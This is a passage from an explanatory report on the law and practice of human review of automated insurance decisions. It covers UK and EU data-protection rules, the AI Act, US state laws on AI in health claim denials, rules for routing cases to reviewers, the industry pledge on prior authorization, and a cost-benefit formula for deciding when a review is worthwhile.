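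The rules for health data remain stricter. An insurer that uses it, even in part, to make a significant decision without meaningful human involvement needs the person's explicit consent. Without that consent, the decision must be necessary for a contract or authorised by law, and one of the UK's "substantial public interest" conditions must also apply. One of those conditions, in the Data Protection Act 2018, is for insurance, including underwriting and claims. Health and life insurers may therefore be able to automate these decisions, but they have to justify each use.

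The consequences of a token human review therefore depend on the line of insurance. A motor insurer owes the customer safeguards that it may have failed to provide, while a health insurer's decision may itself be unlawful.

### The ICO's draft guidance

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making, lists denial of insurance among the effects that may make a decision significant. The same decision may matter much more to some people than to others, and an insurer that can't reliably tell them apart should give everyone the safeguards. This would help the driver, since her insurer is unlikely to know how much £180 matters to her.

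For human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should have the authority and discretion to change the decision, and should consider the data behind it. The reviewer should also have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks. All this has to happen every time, before the decision takes effect, and the company should keep a record of it. Applied to ways of handling the driver's claim, the draft gives these results:

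| Arrangement | Meaningful human involvement? |
|---|---|
| The system decides alone and a handler looks if the driver complains | No, because the handler comes in after the decision |
| The system decides and handlers check a sample of claims | No for claims outside the sample |
| The system pays in full alone and passes possible deductions to a handler | None in the automatic payments; in the deductions, it depends on the handler |
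| The system recommends and a handler decides | Only if the handler weighs the evidence and is free to disagree |
| A handler decides and the system checks | Yes, unless the handler simply gives way to the system |

In Allianz's Project Nemo, an employee approves each payment based on an AI agent's summary. A British insurer that copied this arrangement would find it harder to show that the employee took the relevant data into account if he or she couldn't easily reach the evidence behind the summary.

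The ICO's draft has a weak point in its treatment of fixed rules. Under the draft, a decision does not count as the system's when software applies a simple rule that a person set in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. UMR's system in America denied emergency claims whose diagnosis codes were missing from a list. An insurer could argue that such a list is also a simple rule. If that argument succeeded, the customer would get none of the safeguards, even though nobody had looked at the claim.

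A diagnosis probably counts as information about the patient, unlike a type of payment card. The ICO also makes clear that designing a system is not meaningful involvement in its later decisions. But the final guidance would be more useful to insurers if it included an example of a fixed rule that denies claims.

The consultation closed on 29 May 2026. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still describes its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming", so insurers have only the draft. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on the subject, under regulations in force since 12 May 2026.

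### Arguments over the looser British rule

Supporters of the change can point to faster decisions and more consistent application of the rules. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), mentions both, along with better fraud detection. A customer with a clear claim gains nothing from waiting for a handler to approve it.

A permissive rule may also encourage companies to admit that a system made the decision and offer the customer the safeguards, whereas a ban on decisions made without a person gives them a reason to hire someone to sign them. But a British company still has an incentive to pretend that a person decided, because it can avoid providing the Article 22C safeguards by claiming meaningful human involvement.

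There is evidence that companies misjudge or overstate what their reviewers do. Among UK organisations that had adopted AI, 84% said they checked its output and 67% said they checked it significantly. But Inside Privacy reports that the ICO, drawing on work with more than 30 employers, found that recruitment tools the employers called decision support were often making the decisions, with no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's finding concerns recruitment, but an insurance handler with a long queue and a high-confidence recommendation works under similar conditions.

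The main objection is that safeguards after a decision put the burden on the person it harmed. The customer has to notice the mistake, understand it and find time to contest it, and many won't do so for £180. The old rule also relied on complaints when a company used the contract exception, but the company first had to justify leaving people out of the decision.

Opponents also cite a survey in which 91% of UK adults were concerned about computers making important decisions without human input. Like the other general polls on AI, it is weak evidence of what customers would accept from an insurer.

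The case for the reform is therefore good for approvals but much less convincing for denials. A rule like Germany's would have let British insurers pay claims quickly without making it easier to refuse them. In any case, the law firm Slaughter and May doubts that the reform is a "green flag" for a more relaxed approach, given the analysis and documentation that the ICO expects in its draft.

The EU may move in the same direction as the UK. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may decide automatically. Under the proposed text, a company could do so even if a person could have taken the same decision. This would make the test of "necessary" much less strict than the Working Party's reading. The proposal was still not law when the Dutch authority fined Uber in August 2026.

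### The AI Act's overseers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with systems as a whole. It classes AI for risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. Claims handling is not on the list, and neither is pricing for cars or homes. A health insurer's model therefore falls under the strictest rules when it sets a patient's premium, but generally not when it refuses to pay for her operation, although the refusal may do her more harm. (A separate entry on public benefits could cover a body that decides on healthcare for a public authority.)

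Even in life and health insurance, the rules apply only to models that meet the Act's definition of AI. The Commission's guidelines exclude from that definition some systems based on long-established methods such as linear or logistic regression. Insurers have used related methods for pricing for decades, so some may argue that their pricing models are not AI systems.

Article 14 requires a high-risk system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and to stop the system. The article specifically mentions that overseers should remain aware of automation bias.

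Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An insurer that builds its own pricing model will have to meet both sets of duties.

These duties mainly concern human oversight and don't require a person to examine every application. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. A life insurer could price thousands of applicants automatically while trained staff watched the results and could intervene. Whether any one applicant received a human decision would still be a question under Article 22 of the GDPR.

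The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, has moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly, so an insurer could run an older pricing model for years without meeting Article 14.

### What EIOPA's Opinion adds

EIOPA's 2025 Opinion is the insurance-specific guidance for AI systems outside the high-risk class, which include most claims models. EIOPA issued it under its power to build a common approach among national supervisors. Supervisors don't have to declare whether they will comply with an Opinion, although they must do so for EIOPA's formal guidelines, and a policyholder can't sue an insurer for ignoring it. The Opinion has practical force because the insurance laws behind it require effective internal controls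 whether or not a model counts as AI.

The Opinion's guidance on human oversight is mostly about who is responsible for what inside the company. Board members are responsible for the overall use of AI and need to know enough about it to understand the risks. Compliance and audit staff check that its use is lawful, and actuaries control the systems within their own field. An insurer may outsource some oversight work but remains responsible for it. Staff need training suited to their roles, and the insurer's policies should set out when and how they escalate a problem.

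The Opinion contains no test of whether a person took a particular decision. A supervisor could find an insurer's committees, training and escalation procedures satisfactory even if its handlers approved every recommended deduction without reading it. The driver would then have to rely on Article 22 and show that her £180 was significant enough for it to apply.

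## American rules on who may deny a claim

In Europe, the legal question is usually how much a person contributed to a decision. American statutes more often specify what kind of person must make the decision, usually only when it goes against the customer. Most of these statutes cover health insurance and apply when an insurer refuses care because it considers the care medically unnecessary, which is legally called an adverse determination.

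### California's SB 1120

*California SB 1120* (2024), in AGORA's archive of AI laws, took effect in January 2025. Under the act, software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may do so. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

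California already reserved these denials for competent clinicians, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024). Most of the act's additions concern the software, which may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. Insurers must review its performance periodically, and the state may inspect it. The software must also not "directly or indirectly cause harm" to the patient. Taken literally, this would make one bad recommendation a violation, and no amount of testing could guarantee that a tool never makes one.

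The rules cover any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so they also apply to software that uses fixed criteria. Cigna denies that its PxDx system is an algorithm, but the denial would matter less under this wording because PxDx would still be software.

When an insurer writes to the patient's doctor about a denial, it must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, which gives the doctor a specific person to dispute the denial with. The letter to the patient must explain the reasons but need not include the name.

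The act is less clear about automatic approvals. The ban covers only denials, delays and changes. The next sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, and an approval is arguably such a determination. But that sentence refers back to a provision that restricts only denials and changes, so automatic approvals are probably still legal.

### Other states' laws

In April 2026, KFF counted nine states with laws on AI in coverage decisions, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) later listed 13. Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington passed their laws in 2026, while Arizona, California, Connecticut, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas already had them. Indiana and Minnesota, which are not on the list, also passed such laws in 2026, bringing the total to at least 15 states by December 2026.

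Most proposals fail. In October 2025, only five of the 57 entries in the *Tracker* kept by Public Citizen, an American consumer group, had become law.

Four works summarise the laws outside California: the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), and Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan's *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026). A dash means that no such duty appears in the summaries.

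| State | Decisions covered | Who reviews, and how | Disclosure and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Denials, delays and changes on medical grounds | A competent licensed clinician considers the provider's advice and the patient's history and circumstances | Written policies, available to the public on request; state inspection |
| Arizona | Denials of claims and prior authorization | A health care provider reviews independently and may not rely solely on another source | – |
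| Illinois | Denials on medical grounds | A "clinical peer", broadly a clinician with comparable qualifications, decides | – |
| Texas | Denials on medical grounds | No automated system may make the decision "wholly or partly" | State inspection at any time |
| Nebraska | Denials, delays and changes on medical grounds | AI may not be the sole basis | Notice to providers and patients, and on the insurer's website |
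| Maryland | Utilization review | The tool must use the patient's own history and circumstances | State inspection; quarterly reports on denials and whether software played a part |
| Washington (from June 2026) | Denials of prior authorization on medical grounds | A licensed clinician considers the same three things as in California | Reviewer's credentials to patient and provider; yearly report on AI-aided denials; state audit |
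| Iowa (July 2026) | Denials, delays and downgrades of prior authorization | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer makes denials and downgrades; AI may not be the sole basis | Reviewer's qualifications to the provider only |
| Indiana (July 2026) | Lower payment through a changed billing code | A health professional reviews the medical record | – |
| Minnesota (August 2026) | Denials of prior authorization and other adverse coverage decisions | A person reviews; AI may not decide alone | Notice to patients and the state |
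| Alabama (October 2026) | Prior authorization | AI may not decide alone; the decision must reflect the patient's history and circumstances | Notice to patients; yearly certificate to the state |
| Colorado (January 2027) | Denials of prior authorization and other adverse coverage decisions | A person reviews; AI may not decide alone | Reports to the state on the use of AI |
| Georgia (January 2027) | Adverse determinations | A person conducts the review, a clinical peer takes part, and AI may not override the peer | – |
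| Utah (January 2027) | Denials of prior authorization on medical grounds | The reviewer uses independent medical judgment | Notice to the state and on the insurer's website |

The reporting duties may prove as useful as the rules about reviewers. Maryland's insurance commissioner can investigate an insurer whose denials rise significantly, especially for emergency care. Washington's figure, the percentage of denials that AI aided, will be harder to interpret. An insurer that used AI to summarise every file might report 100%, while one that used a worse tool on a few files might report 5%.

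### What "sole basis" leaves open

Many of these laws forbid insurers from denying care on the sole basis of AI. Suppose a tool recommends ending a patient's nursing care after 16 days. A doctor reads the tool's summary, checks that it has the right patient and signs the denial. The insurer could argue that AI was not the sole basis, because a doctor took part and relied on facts from the patient's records. The "sole basis" wording rules out a denial that nobody saw, but it doesn't specify how much the person must contribute. European regulators had the same problem with the word "solely".

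Some state legislatures have described the reviewer's work in more detail. In Washington, the reviewer must consider the provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances, so an inspector can at least check whether anyone opened the medical record. Utah's reviewer must exercise independent judgment and may not rely solely on "recommendations from any other source", according to The National Law Review. That wording should cover pressure from a manager as well as advice from a machine, though it is hard to tell from a signed form whether the reviewer's judgment was independent.

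Georgia's law requires a clinical peer to participate in the review, but the peer could do so by answering one question from the person who runs it. The law also bars AI from overriding the peer's judgment, which helps only if the peer has formed a judgment.

Texas law, as the American Medical Association quotes it, prohibits the use of an automated system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", and doesn't use the term "sole basis". The Kansas Legislative Research Department takes this to mean that insurers may use AI only for administrative support and fraud detection. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* describes the same law as a ban on automated denials without human oversight. On the first reading, a Texas insurer couldn't let a prediction of the patient's length of stay contribute to a denial at all, while on the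 second it could if a doctor oversaw the result. The word "partly" favours the first reading, but an insurer could argue that a tool that only gives advice doesn't "make" any part of the decision.

### Administrative denials, lower payments and delays

Most state laws cover only decisions about medical necessity. KFF notes that they don't necessarily cover administrative decisions, such as whether the plan excludes a treatment. An insurer that described a refusal as an exclusion, as UMR did with some emergency claims, might therefore argue that no clinician needed to review the claim.

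Some rules also cover downcoding, in which an insurer pays for care but replaces the billing code on the claim with a lower-paying one. For example, a doctor might bill $200 for a long, complicated appointment and be paid $130 for a simple one. Indiana's law bars insurers from downcoding a claim based solely on AI unless a health professional has reviewed the medical record. Because software can also inflate bills, the law's limits on providers are relevant too, and they bar providers from using AI to submit claims without human review. Illinois will require physician-led review of downcoding from January 2028.

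The California, Nebraska and Iowa rules all mention delay. California also gives insurers five business days for most decisions made before or during treatment, and 72 hours when waiting could seriously endanger the patient. These periods begin only when the insurer has received the information it reasonably needs and has requested, so a tool that automatically requests more records can postpone a decision without denying anything. The insurer must tell the patient and provider in writing what is missing. A regulator could treat a needless request as a delay by software, but only after someone noticed the pattern.

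### Federal rules and the employees whom state laws miss

Medicare Advantage has the clearest federal rule. Since January 2024, its private plans have had to decide medical necessity "based on the circumstances of each specific individual", and a physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review denials. Plans may still use algorithms to help. In 2024, CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, also proposed requiring plans to provide services equitably whether people or automated systems were involved, but it left this requirement out of the final rule in April 2025.

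Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, has a less specific rule. When a private company manages the cover, "an individual" with appropriate expertise must make any decision to deny services. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it seems to exclude a denial by software alone, since software is not an individual. It doesn't specify how much work the individual must do.

CMS is also testing AI in traditional Medicare, where the government pays providers directly. In its WISeR pilot, technology companies handle prior authorization for certain services in six states. When CMS announced the pilot in 2025, it promised that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make the final decision to refuse a request. Outsiders have trouble checking how this works, and KFF reports that attempts to obtain information about the companies' tools have led to litigation.

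The largest gap in the state laws affects people who get health cover through work. California's SB 1120 protects employees whose employer buys cover from an insurance company. Most American workers with cover from an employer are instead in self-insured plans, in which the employer pays the medical bills itself and hires an insurance company only to process claims. ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, generally exempts private employers' self-insured plans from state insurance laws, and would probably override state rules on AI in claims review as well. As a result, two Californians with cards from the same insurance company may have different protections.

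ERISA entitles workers in the plans it covers to a "full and fair" review of their claims, but the Labor Department has not explained what that means when an employer's plan uses AI. The department's lawsuit against UMR suggests that it considers it unlawful to deny claims in bulk without evaluating each one, but the case settled without a ruling on the point. Employers must also act in their employees' interests and monitor the companies they hire, but KFF notes that employees have not yet succeeded in suing employers for neglecting these duties in health plans.

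### Motor, home and workers' compensation insurance

Outside health insurance, most customers depend on older laws that don't mention AI. Most states have a version of the NAIC's model law on unfair claims practices, which forbids an insurer to refuse a claim without a reasonable investigation. Regulators often have to show that the insurer did this as a general business practice. This is easier to show when a model has made the same mistake in thousands of claims than when one employee has been careless. But the model law doesn't require the investigator to be human, and an insurer could argue that a well-tested system investigates minor car damage more thoroughly than a tired employee would.

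Customers can also sue for bad faith. Lawyers at Cohen Ziffer argue in Law360 that an insurer's use of software to optimise payouts may strengthen such a claim. This could help the owner of a burned house, but a driver who has lost $180 is unlikely to find a lawyer willing to take the case.

The NAIC's 2023 model bulletin explains how existing insurance laws apply to AI in every line, from pricing to claims. By early April 2026, at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it. Insurers should keep written policies for their AI systems, and regulators can ask for evidence of validation, testing and audits. *New Jersey Adopts NAIC Protocol for Use of AI in Insurance*, written for policyholders by the law firm Anderson Kill, praises New Jersey's version for emphasising human involvement. But the bulletin treats human involvement mainly as a factor in judging how risky a system is, and doesn't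 require a person to make any particular denial.

Colorado has gone further in regulating models. Since November 2023, it has required life insurers to report how they review AI models and use outside data such as credit scores and purchasing habits. It planned to apply similar rules to car and health insurers from October 2025. These rules improve human oversight of the system, but they don't entitle a claimant to have a person decide the claim.

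### Florida's HB 527 and New Jersey's A5494

Florida came close to requiring one in almost every line of insurance. The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) would have covered insurers in general, workers' compensation carriers (which pay for injuries at work) and health maintenance organizations. A "qualified human professional" would have had to make every decision to deny a claim or reduce a payment. If AI had helped to process the claim, that person would first have had to:

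1. analyse the facts and the policy independently of the AI system;
2. check the accuracy of the system's output;
3. determine that the policy did not cover the claim, or that the payment should be lower.

Under this bill, a handler would have had to examine the photographs of the driver's scratched door before the insurer withheld any payment. The insurer would also have had to record who made the decision, the basis for it, and the date and time. Those times alone could have shown that a reviewer had signed 50 denials in ten seconds.

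The bill had weaknesses too. The professional needed only the legal authority to adjust or deny claims, so the bill itself did not require a doctor even for medical claims. The denial letter would have given contact details and an identifying number instead of the professional's name. It would also have stated that AI was not the sole basis for the decision, but insurers could easily have printed that statement on every letter.

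An earlier bill, The Florida Senate's *CS for SB 794* (2025), mentioned "algorithms" alongside AI and machine learning. HB 527 dropped the word, which might have encouraged insurers to argue that a fixed list of codes was not AI. They would still have needed a person to make the denial, but could have claimed that the three steps didn't apply.

The Florida House passed HB 527 by 108 votes to 0 on March 5, 2026. The bill died in the Senate Rules Committee eight days later (The Florida Senate, *CS/CS/HB 527*, 2026). A related Senate bill died in another committee the same day.

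New Jersey is considering a narrower bill, A5494. According to *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials* (Santiago, 2026), it would ban using AI to make the final decision to deny home, car and flood claims, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. If each wrongly automated denial counted as a violation, the penalty could far exceed the $180 an insurer might save by not paying for a door. But the ban might not cover an insurer that paid for the bumper and deducted the door, unless the law treated a reduced payment as a partial denial.

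Brodner (2026) reported in *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions* that an Assembly committee approved a bill on AI in insurance claims, apparently this one, on November 16, 2026. The bill then still needed approval from both houses and the governor.

### Arguments over cost and speed

Insurers objected more to the details of California's act than to its principle. Three of their associations told legislators that health plans had used automated tools for years to save time and reduce paperwork, but not in isolation, and that health professionals monitored the tools. Their main objection was to a draft that, as they read it, required the reviewer to have the same specialty as the requesting doctor, or a similar one. They called this unnecessary, because the law already required a competent reviewer and provided for independent medical review of disputes, and said it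 would "only add more costs".

The objection to requiring specialist reviewers was reasonable, because specialists are scarce and expensive. The final act requires only that the reviewer be competent in the clinical issues. This allows a weaker reviewer, but it also spares a patient with a rare condition from waiting for one of the few specialists who treat it.

The California Medical Association, which sponsored the bill, replied that AI could help providers but that faulty or outdated data could lead to wrong decisions, so a clinician should have final approval. The association represents doctors, so it has an interest in giving them the final decision. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, gave a more specific reason: the software's criteria can lag behind medical research. A doctor who knows about a new treatment could then correct a denial even if the software had applied its criteria correctly.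 The senator who wrote the bill said it would add safeguards without discouraging insurers from using the technology.

The cost of human review depends mostly on whether software may still approve requests. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 requests a year and its system approves 90,000 of them. If a doctor paid $150 an hour spends ten minutes on each of the other 10,000, the reviews cost $250,000, or $2.50 per request received. Reviewing all 100,000 would cost $2.5 million and make patients with clear cases wait. A rule that requires review only for denials avoids most of that expense, but it also gives the insurer a new reason to approve borderline requests, since each denial adds $25 in review costs and an approval adds none.

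### Federal pre-emption

ERISA already limits these statutes through federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. The Trump administration wants to extend pre-emption to state AI laws more generally. An executive order of December 2025 called for legal challenges to state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to bring them, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026). The order does not itself repeal any state law, and states still adopted 280 AI-related measures in 2026.

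The first big dispute was over Colorado's general AI law, which the AI company xAI challenged in court in April 2026. The Justice Department supported the suit, and a federal court paused enforcement. Colorado then replaced the law with a narrower one that exempts most activities of organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, including health insurers. Colorado's separate act on AI in coverage decisions still applies to those insurers. By mid-2026 the Justice Department had taken no other action against state AI laws, according to Manatt Health.

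Congress could override state laws on insurance denials. An attempt to ban state AI regulation for ten years failed in 2025, but the White House has since asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while preserving general consumer protection. Laws on insurance denials could be treated as either. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill published in June 2026, would override state laws on developing AI models. It would probably not affect laws on insurance denials, because they regulate how insurers use models, not how developers build them.

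The National Health Law Program warns that the executive order may weaken enforcement and push states towards milder rules. A state could avoid some of this risk with a rule that requires a qualified person to make every denial and does not mention AI. Medicaid already has such a rule, as California did before SB 1120.

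## Choosing which cases a person reviews

Laws in some American states require a person to review medical denials. For most other decisions, insurers use a routing rule to choose which cases a person sees. Reviewers can't correct mistakes in cases the rule doesn't send them, however skilled they are.

### Seven routing rules

| Cases sent to a person | Mistakes the rule tends to catch | Mistakes it tends to miss |
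|---|---|---|
| Every adverse decision | Wrong denials, large and small | Wrong payments, and harm that the system doesn't record as a denial |
| Low model confidence | Close calls, such as a blurred photograph | Mistakes the model makes with high confidence |
| High stakes | Costly errors, such as refusing an operation | Small errors, however many there are |
| Vulnerable customers | Errors affecting people who would struggle to cope or complain | Errors affecting people whose difficulties the insurer doesn't know about |
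| Unusual facts | Errors in claims unlike those the model learned from | Errors in claims that look ordinary |
| A random sample | A few errors of every common kind | Most individual errors |
| Any case where the customer asks | Errors that customers notice and dispute | Errors that customers overlook or accept |

Routing by confidence saves a lot of work, but it misses mistakes the model is confident about. Many models attach a probability to each answer, and an insurer could send a person every denial in which the model is less than 80% confident. In the earlier example, a model made 10,800 denials on 100,000 claims, and 1,800 of them were wrong. Suppose 3,000 of the denials fall below 80%, and 1,100 of those are wrong. Handlers would see most of the mistakes by reading little more than a quarter of the denials, but another 700 people would receive a wrong denial that nobody had checked.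 The driver with the scraped car could easily be one of them, because a model that has learned to treat reflections on dark paint as old scratches may be very confident about her door.

Claim size is an easy but rough measure of the stakes, since a cheap scan can reveal a cancer. IAIS suggests judging an AI system's risk partly by how easily an outcome can be reversed and whether the law requires that type of insurance. Insurers could apply the same tests to single cases. Cancelling a car policy would then deserve human review even if the premium was small, because the customer can't legally drive to work without cover.

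The IAIS criteria also include the effect on vulnerable customers, but insurers often don't know which customers are vulnerable. A man claiming for a burst pipe may not mention that his wife died last month. Software can detect unusual facts more easily. A claim for a car adapted for a disability would probably stand out, but one with a mistyped accident date would not, because it looks like any other claim for an accident before the policy began.

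Random samples are better for measuring errors than for correcting them. If 1,800 of an insurer's 10,800 denials were wrong, a random 2% sample would contain 216 denials, about 36 of them wrong. The insurer could correct those 36 and estimate that about one denial in six was wrong, but the other 1,764 wrong denials would stand. Letting customers request a human review would catch some of these, but only when the customer suspects a mistake. Insurers can combine several rules for selecting cases and send a case to a person if any one of them applies.

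### Machines that approve and people who deny

The simplest combination is to let the system approve cases and have a person decide any it does not approve. In the example, the system would pay 89,200 claims immediately and pass 10,800 to handlers.

One weakness of having the system approve every case it finds acceptable is that handlers know it declined to approve the cases they receive, and they may treat this as advice to deny them. This may be one reason UnitedHealthcare's staff denied more requests when the company tested such a system, though the company had another explanation.

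Mello and colleagues want health insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests. A medical professional would assess more complex requests without an AI-written summary or recommendation to deny. Mello and colleagues accept that this would save less time. Reviewers would also lose a tool that might find a helpful page in a long medical record. Insurers could instead let reviewers use the tool after forming a first view.

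Automatic approval can also attract abuse. If repairers learn that the system pays every estimate below £500, some will start writing estimates for £495. Insurers therefore need to check a random sample of payments too.

### The American health insurers' pledge

In June 2025, American health insurers made six promises about prior authorization, including clinician review of every medical denial. Their plans covered nearly eight in ten Americans, according to CMS (2025). AHIP and BCBSA's *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026), a presentation to state regulators by two health insurer associations, lists the promise of clinician review under the heading "AI Limited to Approvals".

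The promise is weaker than its heading suggests. It doesn't mention AI, so software could recommend a denial and write the summary as long as a clinician reviewed the result. It also doesn't cover denials on administrative grounds. Insurers described it as their existing practice. In a letter to a national group of state legislators, AHIP (2025) called medical review "a standard already in place".

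There is little evidence on whether insurers keep this promise. AHIP wrote in its letter that the plans' progress would be tracked and reported. The 2026 presentation estimates that insurers' changes will lead to about 11% fewer prior authorizations that year and describes clearer letters and better continuity for patients who change plans, but its progress overview has nothing on medical review. A federal official had also spoken of public dashboards, but none existed by July 2026, according to KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process*.

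Doctors' answers come closest to testing whether the promise was kept. The AMA survey in which only 24% of doctors reported consistent review by qualified clinicians dates from December 2025, six months after the promise took effect, according to Physicians Practice (2026). Some of the doctors had also taken part in peer-to-peer reviews, in which the patient's doctor discusses the case with an insurer's representative. The AMA reports that 16% of these doctors said the representative often or always had the right qualifications.

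These answers are impressions. A doctor may not know who reviewed a denial, or may judge a reviewer harshly after losing the argument. The answers also don't show that insurers skipped the reviews. Insurers could respond by publishing reviewers' specialties and how long reviewers spent on each denial. State regulators planned to meet on August 31, 2026, to question other interested parties about the pledge, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026).

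Insurers have also made a promise about automatic approval. By 2027, they are to give at least 80% of their approvals in real time when doctors send complete requests electronically. Because the target counts only approvals, an insurer can meet it while denying many requests. Suppose one insurer receives 100,000 complete requests and approves 60,000, of which 48,000 are immediate, so it meets the target exactly. A second insurer receives the same number and approves 90,000, of which 70,000 are immediate. It misses the target, at 78%, even though it gave 22,000 more immediate approvals than the first.

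The National Health Law Program's *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments* objects that the pledge doesn't define "real time" and rewards speed over careful individual review. A fast approval does the patient no harm. The objection is stronger if the clinicians who review the remaining requests are also pressured to work quickly.

Insurers may also be slow to reach the target. They plan to adopt common standards for electronic requests on a rolling basis from January 1, 2027, according to Thornton (2026) in *AHIP's Jeanette Thornton on Prior Authorization Reform, Midterms*. Federal rules require certain plans to have the necessary software connections ready by that date. Heath (2026) reported in *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* that few plans were prepared in November 2026.

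### How harm escapes a rule about denials

A rule that sends every denial to a person depends on what the system records as a denial. If the system counts partial payments like the driver's £210 as approvals, nobody will review them. The insurer can prevent this by having a person review every claim that the system would not pay in full.

Requests for documents are harder to deal with, because many are reasonable. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Health plans take next step to streamline and simplify prior authorization*, insurers say that incomplete paperwork often delays decisions and that doctors must correct it before an insurer can reconsider the request. But a system could ask for one document after another until the customer gave up. If the insurer then closed the file as incomplete, its denial rate would not change. A person could check any repeat request for documents on the same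 file, and every file that the insurer is about to close because the customer hasn't replied.

A fraud flag can have a similar effect. The system puts the claim on hold, and the customer may wait months for a decision. A short hold gives an investigator time to call the repairer. After a fixed period, perhaps five working days, someone should have to justify withholding the money.

In health insurance, a denial can also come after an approval. KFF Health News describes the case of Jocelyn Austin, whose insurer, Independent Health, approved weeks of inpatient treatment for addiction. She later received a bill for more than $12,000 because the insurer had not paid for the treatment. It had warned in its approval letters that "authorization is not a guarantee of claim payment". The insurer said the services differed from those it had approved, that the medical record did not support the bill,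 and that an outside consultant had confirmed this. The case doesn't appear to involve AI, and the insurer may have been right. But the pledge on medical review covers only prior authorization, so a system could approve care in advance and then deny the bill without breaking the pledge.

Harm from pricing is the easiest to miss. A £4,000 quote to insure a small car will turn away most applicants, just as a refusal would, but the system records only a quote. Price rises at renewal can be less obvious than a high first quote. The IAIS reports that supervisors have often found higher profit margins on loyal customers than on new ones, so some people pay more without being a greater risk.

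An insurer could have a person check every renewal that rises by more than, say, 30%. The reviewer might find that the system had counted one accident twice, but could not tell from a single file whether the profit margin was too high.

### When a review is worth its cost

Insurers can weigh the chance of an error against the harm it would do by reviewing a case when:

q × L × d > c

Here q is the chance that the system's output is wrong, L is the customer's loss if the error stands, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and c is the cost of the review. Multiplying q, L and d gives the average loss that a review prevents.

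In the example, one denial in six is wrong, so q is 1/6. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of wrong denials, and each review takes 15 minutes of a handler's time at $50 an hour, or $12.50. Reviewing the denial of a $2,000 claim then prevents an average loss of about $133, far more than the review costs. For a $50 claim, the average loss prevented is about $3, which is less than the cost. The break-even point is a claim of $187.50, so an American driver who lost $180 over a scratched door would not get a review.

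The insurer can improve on this by estimating q, the chance that a denial is wrong, separately for each case. A denial with a 5% chance of being wrong justifies a review only if the claim is worth more than $625, while one with a 50% chance justifies a review above $62.50. The rule then accounts for both the model's confidence and the value of the claim, but it works only if the model's probabilities are accurate.

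If careless reviewers catch only 2% of wrong denials, the break-even point rises to $3,750, and an insurer could use the formula to justify abandoning most reviews. It should first check whether better reviews would be worth their cost. If reviews lasting twice as long caught 90% of the errors, they would cost $25 each, but the break-even point would fall to about $167, and the driver would get her review.

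The formula also requires the insurer to count the customer's loss as its own. But the insurer pays for the review, and must also pay the claim if the reviewer finds that it was wrongly denied. An insurer that considered only its own short-term costs would review payments but not denials. This is a good reason for laws that require review of denials, even if they sometimes require it for a claim too small to justify the cost.

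### What the formula leaves out

Reviewers can also overturn correct denials. In the example, there are five correct denials for every wrong one, so if reviewers reverse 40% of the wrong denials and 8% of the correct ones, they approve as many invalid claims as valid ones. The review might still be worthwhile, because losing $2,000 usually hurts a family more than paying it hurts an insurer. But other customers eventually bear some of the cost of wrong payments, so an insurer should measure both kinds of reversal.

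The formula may also be unfair to people with small claims. Many of them probably own old cars and cheap furniture, and $180 may be a serious loss for them. An average value of q can also hide differences between groups of customers. In the earlier example, the model refused valid claims from customers over 75 four times as often as those from other customers, so an insurer that used the same q for everyone would probably review too few of the older customers' denials.

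Schwarcz's argument about dignity is harder to include in the formula. If customers are entitled to have someone consider their loss, a review has some value even when the denial is correct. The insurer could add a fixed amount to its left side, but nobody has a good way to decide whether that amount should be $1 or $100.

The last omission is probably the easiest to fix. The formula counts only a review's value to the case being reviewed, so insurers should also set aside time to review a random sample of small claims. Suppose a model wrongly denies 1,000 claims of $50 because of the same fault. Each claim is too small to qualify for review, but together the customers lose $50,000. Reviewing 30 of the claims would cost the insurer $375 and might reveal the fault, allowing the insurer to pay all 1,000 customers.

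### How many reviewers an insurer needs

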